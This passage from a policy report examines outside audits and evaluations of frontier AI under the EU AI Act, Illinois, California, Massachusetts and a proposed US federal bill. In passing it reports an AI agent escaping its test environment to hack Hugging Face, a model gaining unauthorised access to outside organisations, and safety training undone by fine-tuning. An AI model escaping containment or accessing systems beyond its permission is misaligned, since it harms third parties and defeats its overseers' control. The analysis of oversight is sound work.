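- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
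- the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the access they had.

An examiner could use this material to check the claim, but five samples are very few. If the company had graded 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would contain no grading errors about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The right to ask for more samples is therefore very important.

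Under the code, the AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Limiting public disclosure in this way partly addresses Google's objection to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, that publishing some figures would reveal trade secrets and help attackers.

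Companies don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. They normally submit the report by the release date, but the office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company first sends a shorter interim report.

The code also deals sensibly with model updates, which can put a Common Criteria certificate in doubt. A company must update its report when it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could do this. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The main weakness is that the company decides whether a change is important enough.

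### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators should get. It can include the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures, which helps evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of knowledge.

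A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. It must justify either exception in its report.

The first exception avoids repeating work for nearly identical models. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Ordinary benchmarks might miss a change like the one Qi and colleagues made when they undid much of a model's safety training with ten examples. The second exception is hard to avoid while so few people can do the work, as the shortage of CMMC assessors showed. But it is most likely to apply to new risks, where qualified evaluators are scarcest and an outside opinion would be most useful.

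The company chooses its evaluators but must explain the choice. Samwald and colleagues include some protections for the evaluators' work. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the AI Office learns what access and resources they had. If an evaluator found no problems after two days with a restricted version of the model, the office would know that this was weak evidence.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. These provisions matter because an academic who gets free access after release has less reason to please the company than the pre-release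 evaluators, who work for it when it wants to launch.

### When the AI Office examines a model

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's three main powers as escalating. The office can ask for documents, then evaluate the model. Finally, the Commission can order the provider to act, which may mean withdrawing the model from the market.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the documents the office received are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

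Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), examiners may get access to the model's weights and the servers that run it, and they may inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. Their access can match that of the provider's own employees. Few outside examiners of any kind have had this much access, and Facebook's assessors had nothing comparable.

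The provider may also have to turn off any logging of what the examiners do. Otherwise it could read their questions and train its next model to answer them well. Access to the servers would also make it harder for the provider to show the examiners one model while serving customers a different one.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than the rules for Facebook's assessor, which Facebook still selects and pays. But the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often got it by working for the developers. The regulation does not automatically bar experts who have had such contracts, which seems a reasonable compromise.

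In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

These powers cover disclosure and accuracy well. They also give examiners the access that inspectability requires, although examiners may have a model's weights without understanding them. Staffing could be a more immediate limit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement was due to begin.

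### The first months of enforcement

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. His law firm represents model providers, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

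Two incidents that summer made the safety questions more pressing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved.

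On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to correct their shortcomings. He said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the two incidents. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the office will have one of the two legal grounds for examining the models itself.

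Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. One plausible reason for doubt is that it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, although a model that breaks out during testing can do real damage by then.

The enforcement steps made public so far are requests for information, so nobody yet knows how well the AI Office's powers to examine a model will work in practice.

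### Certificates for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act does provide for certificates, but for high-risk systems, which it defines mostly by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. In some cases a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, does the checking and issues a certificate.

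Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a frontier model. The developer has to evaluate the model for systemic risk, and the company has to assess the tool against the high-risk requirements, though it can do this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions, can currently require a notified body. Certifying such a system would provide little evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

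| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses (Annex III) | High-risk products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability, presumed from compute | Use, such as hiring | AI safety component in a regulated product |
| Usual examiner | Provider, with outside evaluators under the code | Provider; sometimes a notified body for biometrics | Depends on the product's own law |
| Certificate | None | Only if a notified body is involved | Only if a notified body is involved |
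| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for frontier models were not delayed, partly because a code of practice could substitute for the missing standards and a single EU office enforces the rules.

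The July amendments also changed who oversees some certificates. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the AI Office is usually responsible for any outside assessment that the system needs before sale. A notified body does the work on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. The Commission can take the task away from a body that does it badly. This arrangement resembles Gray's proposal for privacy assessments in the United States.

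The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024, and some auditors gave negative opinions, so the audits have produced public evidence of failures to comply. The Commission still investigates platforms itself. It opened its case against X in December 2023, before X's first audit report, and fined the company €120 million two years later over its blue checkmarks, advertising archive and restrictions on researchers. When a platform has built-in AI, the platform's risk assessment and audit are now the starting point for checking that AI too, but the AI Office can still run its own investigation.

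## Audit laws in Illinois and California, and the Massachusetts bill

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Much of the law resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the audit is the main addition. The developer hires a private auditor to do the work, whereas in the EU the AI Office can examine a model itself.

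### Who needs an audit, and when

The audit duty in section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to any "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

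The revenue condition spares small companies the cost of an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells much, so one with $400 million in revenue could train the world's most capable model without needing an audit.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. A developer that first qualifies after that gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. Suppose a company earned $800 million in 2027 and starts training its first model above the threshold on 1 March 2028:

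- On 1 March it becomes a large frontier developer. It needs a published frontier AI framework immediately, because the 90 days apply only to the audit.
- On 30 May the audit duty begins.
- Say the auditor delivers its report on 1 December. The developer then has until 31 December to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not specify the period it must cover. If the auditor took a year, the public would learn in mid-2029 how the company had handled models it might already have replaced.

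### The auditor's qualifications and access

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, and it would not need a state licence.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule excludes a firm that also earns large consulting fees from the developer. The same firm can do the audit every year, and its staff can take jobs at the developer as soon as the audit ends.

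The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The act does not mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that some checks require it, but the developer could reply that records are enough for a compliance audit.

The developer may make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These restrictions are understandable when a document describes how to get around a model's safeguards. But an auditor who can't take notes on hundreds of test records will struggle to show later what it based its conclusions on.

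### What the audit verifies

The auditor tests whether the developer has complied with section 10, which contains several duties besides the audit itself.

| Duty in section 10 | What the auditor can check | What may go untested |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects | Whether it covers all ten | Whether its promises are demanding enough |
| Follow the framework | Whether the developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised | Whether the tests and safeguards work |
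| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Whether it came out on time with the required summaries | Whether the tests support what readers will conclude |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally | Whether the developer sent them on schedule | Whether it found the important risks |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Whether the statements match the records | Reasonable statements made in good faith that turn out to be wrong |

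The first four duties mostly concern disclosure and whether the developer follows its own rules, while the last also covers accuracy. For example, a developer might publish the invented sentence from the first section, "Tests found no serious help with biological weapons". If its records showed serious help in 3 of 20 runs and it had left those runs out, the auditor should report a violation.

The auditor's task is harder if the tests were honest but too small. In the first section's example, a trial with 40 volunteers could not have ruled out serious help. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether relying on 40 people was reasonable.

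A developer could also pass easily by promising little, because the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" subjects such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors. Gray found the same weakness in Facebook's assessments.

Section 10 does not require anyone to find out why a model acts as it does, so the audit does not cover inspectability. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the model is safe.

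The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

The most informative part could be a required "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. For example, an auditor could report that the head of safety cannot delay a release, even if the framework never promised that power. It is hard to predict how much auditors will write because the act does not define "internal controls", as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

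### Who sees the report

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It chooses the redactions itself, but they must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

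State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act gives them only the redacted version. DLA Piper finds no provision explicitly entitling any state body to the full text. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps through litigation. But the attorney general would need grounds to sue, and those might be in the redacted passages.

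This is less than other regulators get. The EU's AI Office receives the model reports of companies that signed its code almost unredacted.

The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of details such as its owners and contacts, but only the attorney general can sue for the act's larger penalties. These are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for violations such as skipping the audit, breaking the developer's own framework or making a false statement that the act prohibits. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. The penalties for breaking the framework give a developer another reason to promise little in it. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

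### The Gujarat trial

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to get a yearly environmental audit, and each hired its own auditor. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year trial began in 2009 and covered 473 factories.

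The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were close to the engineers'.

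The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a factory complied. If there were 100 factories and all seven reported violations were real, the other 93 got clean reports, but only 41 of them met the limit. A clean report should have raised the estimated probability that a factory complied from 41% to just 44% (41/93).

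Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. The regulator later adopted random assignment.

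### How far the result carries over to AI

Illinois uses roughly the arrangement that the trial replaced. Its ban on fees that depend on the audit's result helps a little, but a developer can still drop a strict auditor after one year and hire a more lenient one. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a practice audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems early. This is sensible, but it would also let a developer learn how strict a firm is before hiring it for the official audit. The act does not require developers to disclose practice audits.

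Auditors could face stronger pressure than in Gujarat, because only a few companies are likely to meet the Illinois definition. A specialist firm that lost one of them as a client could lose much of its income, whereas a pollution auditor who lost one factory as a client could look for work at hundreds of others.

The audit reports will be public, so a large accounting firm would risk its reputation by doing a poor audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this argument and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also shows the argument's limits, since the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving them.

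Repeating the auditor's work would be harder for AI. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a second auditor could check whether a developer tested all twelve of its releases. But whether a developer "substantially complied" is partly a matter of judgement. If auditors were paid to agree with a second auditor, they might be less willing to report unusual problems that the second auditor missed.

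The trial also changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Random assignment might do less on its own, and it would be difficult with only three or four qualified auditors. Developers could also fairly object to letting in a firm whose security they had not checked.

Even so, the trial is a good reason to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. A public body could choose from a list of qualified firms and let the developer object on grounds of security or conflict of interest. This is close to what Gray proposed for privacy assessments. The developer could still pay, as long as the auditor's income did not depend on pleasing it. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and legislators could extend that fee to cover audits.

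### California's standards and registry

California has passed two laws about AI auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Governor Newsom approved both on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs by 1 January 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it examines. It must also set out how it will suspend or remove IVOs, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it examines, provided, as in Illinois, that the fee does not depend on the result.

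The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and a California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This is less protection than Commissioner Ohlhausen wanted for companies with approved data security.

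AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. To register, auditors must supply information including their certifications, the standards they apply and a description of their services, but they do not have to pass an examination. The registry must also carry a notice that the state does not endorse the firms listed. Registration is therefore weaker evidence of competence than designation as an IVO.

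AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they designed or operated for the client.
- Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee has to wait 12 months before auditing it.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- Firms must turn down an audit if any business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

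The last rule might apply to an auditor that gets most of its clients through one compliance software company, the problem the AICPA warned its members about. But licensed accountants count as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the AICPA's code. Complaints about them also go to the state's accountancy board for investigation.

Another useful rule requires the auditor to report what it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If a developer withheld its test records, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the client, but not to publish it. The auditor must also keep the documents that support its findings for ten years, which would be difficult if a developer restricted copying, as Illinois allows.

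The two laws may have little effect on frontier developers until California requires audits of them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, described the laws to MLex (2026) as a first step towards such requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. The Assure Act, a California bill, would go much further than the two laws by placing outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

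Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation.

### The Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations

The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision, as part of an economic development bill, that would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of the risks from a developer's models. The details come from an amendment that Senator Rush offered on 23 July 2026, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The audit closely follows the Illinois one, and the evaluation is new.

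The duties would apply to large frontier developers. An earlier Senate bill covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to BillTrack50. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any model it uses internally that is materially more capable than those.

The risk report must give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The invented sentence about biological weapons would fail this test on its own. The developer would have to add at least how many people took part, how they performed and what it counted as "serious" help. A reader could then tell that 40 volunteers were too few.

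The independent evaluation differs from the Illinois audit in most respects.

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | How large is each catastrophic risk, and is the developer's report on it sound? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, answers to questions and the most capable models |
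| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator |
| Who pays | The developer | Public or pooled funds if available; otherwise the developer |

The developer would also have to hire an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report. If it published a report on day 0 and had an evaluation on day 30, it would need another evaluation by day 150. A new risk report would follow by day 180. Three evaluations a year would keep up with new models much better than one audit.

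Evaluators would have to state whether they disagree with any claim in the risk report, including the overall level of each risk, which makes the evaluation an adequacy assessment. They would also assess whether the models can automate AI research and whether that makes catastrophic risks worse or harder to control. Finally, they would review whether the developer's redactions are appropriate, which Illinois does not require anyone to do.

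The amendment does not prescribe any particular tests. It requires only an independent assessment that takes into account the models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards, although Senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill*, calls the evaluation "in-depth, independent safety testing". An evaluator could meet the requirement partly by reviewing the developer's own tests. The amendment also does not specify whether access to a model includes its internals, which an evaluator would need to investigate why the model acts as it does.

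The rules on payment partly resemble the system tested in Gujarat. If legislators provide the money, the attorney general would have to arrange government or pooled funding for evaluators. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators based partly on their record of finding real problems, which would give them a reason to be thorough. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, so it could avoid those with the best records.

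The first evaluations could take place before standards for evaluators exist. The audit and evaluation duties would begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that had already qualified for 180 days, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to set those standards.

None of this is certain to become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the bill 148–2 on 8 July without any frontier AI provisions. The Senate passed its version on 24 July, and a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July. Both chambers have to pass a final version by 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills expire. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about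 the proposal.

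## United States federal proposals: licensed verifiers and a testing body

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace the state audit laws with a federal system. It includes a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois and adds a continuing adequacy assessment, in which a private firm with a federal licence judges whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Neither plan is law. The government has a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, but it has not published the rules.

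### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It sorts these companies by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates.

- A **frontier developer** meets only the compute threshold. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
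- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, register with the government, and hire an auditor every year.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed IVO.

Take three invented companies that have all trained a model above the compute threshold.

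| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $30 million | $4 billion | Frontier | None |
| Birch | $4 billion | $14 billion | Large | Yearly compliance audit |
| Cedar | $9 billion | $12 billion | Very large | Yearly audit and continuing assessment |

Alder could have the most capable model of the three, and no outsider would have to check it. Birch has spent more than Cedar but would avoid the adequacy assessment because its revenue is lower. The revenue conditions are hard to justify, since the spending conditions already exclude small companies, and a company that has spent $4 billion can afford an auditor. Still, the bill would require audits of some companies that the Illinois law leaves out, such as a start-up with $400 million in revenue that has spent $1 billion.

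A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them. That is a mistake for the compute threshold because, as their methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains, but the Under Secretary could respond only by leaving the threshold unchanged.

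### The yearly compliance audit

Much of the wording on the audit is close to that of the Illinois law, including the ban on fees that depend on the result and the developer's right to restrict note-taking.

The federal version is stronger. The auditor would get access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising very little. Penalties could be much larger because each day of a violation would count as a separate violation. A developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, while Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

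But the federal audit would cover only compliance with the framework, while the Illinois audit also covers the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The federal bill does forbid developers to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in their report on a model or to "convey a false impression" there. The invented sentence from the first section, "Tests found no serious help with biological weapons", is literally true, but it might break this rule if the developer knew that a trial with 40 volunteers could not have ruled out serious help. However, no outsider would have the job of looking for such a sentence at a company like Birch.

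Two provisions also conflict over who sees the full audit report. One gives federal officials access to a redacted copy, while the other requires a developer that redacts what it publishes to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version.

### The continuing assessment by a licensed verifier

Cedar's IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including the risk from models that Cedar uses only internally. The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. A fixed sequence follows each report:

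1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within seven days of that answer, the IVO signs an opinion on whether the response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the key findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

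This is a better line of communication than the one at Facebook, where PwC sent its explanation for the FTC through the company. If an IVO concludes that new information or a change to a model has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineers repeated auditors' measurements in the Gujarat trial. But the bill makes these repeat checks optional, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that some would happen.

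The developer would still choose its IVO. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult if most of its income comes from three or four AI developers. The Under Secretary would set the details in conflict-of-interest rules. The bill's provisions on IVOs also don't repeat the ban on fees that depend on the result.

The main deterrent to lax work is the loss of the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This gives IVOs a good reason to be strict, but also a reason to recommend many more corrections than they think necessary, because a long list would protect them if something went wrong.

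To hold the IVO liable for a catastrophe, victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, since a firm would struggle to insure against a disaster that killed thousands. But near-total immunity removes the threat of lawsuits that helps keep other auditors careful.

An IVO would get unredacted records and access to the developer's staff and "systems". The bill does not specify whether this access includes the model's weights, which an examiner would need in order to study the model's internals. The omission is odd because the clause on state laws lists weights, training data and source code among the things that states could no longer make developers hand over to outside examiners.

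In an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, its research fellow Daniel King calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing risks from frontier AI. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a firm whose methods had become obsolete. This flexibility is useful because a good test can be out of date within a year. However, two IVOs could apply different tests to similar models, and the bill does not require anyone to publish the plans that describe those tests.

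### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

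The most natural way to apply this standard is to compare expected values. If B is the value of the benefits, L is the loss in a catastrophe and p is its probability, the model passes when

B > p × L.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills a million people. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so L is about $13 trillion. The model passes if p is below

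$20 billion / $13 trillion ≈ 0.0015,

or about 0.15%. One competent assessor might put the probability at 0.01%, which gives an expected loss of $1.3 billion, and the model passes easily. Another might say 1%, for an expected loss of $130 billion, and the model fails. No available test can settle which of them is right. Even the trial with 40 volunteers left an uncertainty of 54 percentage points about how much the model helped with a harmless stand-in task. The assessors would also need to know how many people want to start a pandemic, and how many of those would succeed with help.

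The benefits are hard to estimate too. Experts on biological weapons have no special skill in forecasting a model's effect on the economy, and most of the information would come from a developer with a reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear what the model should be compared with. If a rival sells one that is almost as good, this model could add little benefit.

The standard would sometimes give bad results even if the assessors knew all the numbers. A model worth $1 trillion would pass with a 7% chance of killing a million people. A developer could also refuse a cheap safeguard. Suppose the model with $20 billion in benefits has a 0.1% chance of causing the pandemic, an expected loss of $13 billion. A $10 million filter that halved that chance would save an expected $6.5 billion, but the model would pass without it.

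An IVO may not have to do this arithmetic, because the bill only requires it to consider probability and size. It could, for example, give catastrophes extra weight, but then the verdict would depend even more on which firm the developer hired. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks reasonably well, but they can measure both in the same patients through clinical trials.

A better standard would be whether the developer has adopted every safeguard worth its cost. Assessors would not need to add up all of a model's benefits, and they could disagree about probabilities and still reach the same verdict. In the example, the filter would be worth buying even if the chance of a pandemic were 100 times lower, since it would still save an expected $65 million.

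As the bill stands, IVOs would probably rely on the benchmarks in their approved plans and look for obvious failures, such as a filter that testers could get around in an hour. This would be useful, but a favourable report, which would show that the developer had met the IVO's benchmarks, would not prove that the benefits outweighed the risk.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO concludes that a model's safeguards have failed in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so a firm reluctant to accuse its client could delay the referral by continuing to investigate.

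The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

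The developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify a provisional order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. The bill would make these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might welcome that limit, because Silicon Valley leaders had complained, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, that recent government steps to slow the release of frontier models were arbitrary.

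An order covers modified versions of the model and normally also later models trained largely on its outputs. An order would be much less effective after a developer published the weights, because people who had downloaded them could keep using their copies.

### The effect on state laws

The bill would pre-empt, or displace, state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers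 for federal penalties.

The bill has no delay for pre-emption, whereas many of the federal duties start late. Suppose the same text became law on 1 March 2027:

- On that day, states could no longer enforce their frontier laws. Developers would have to publish the federal report with each new model.
- By 28 August, the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for frameworks and IVOs.
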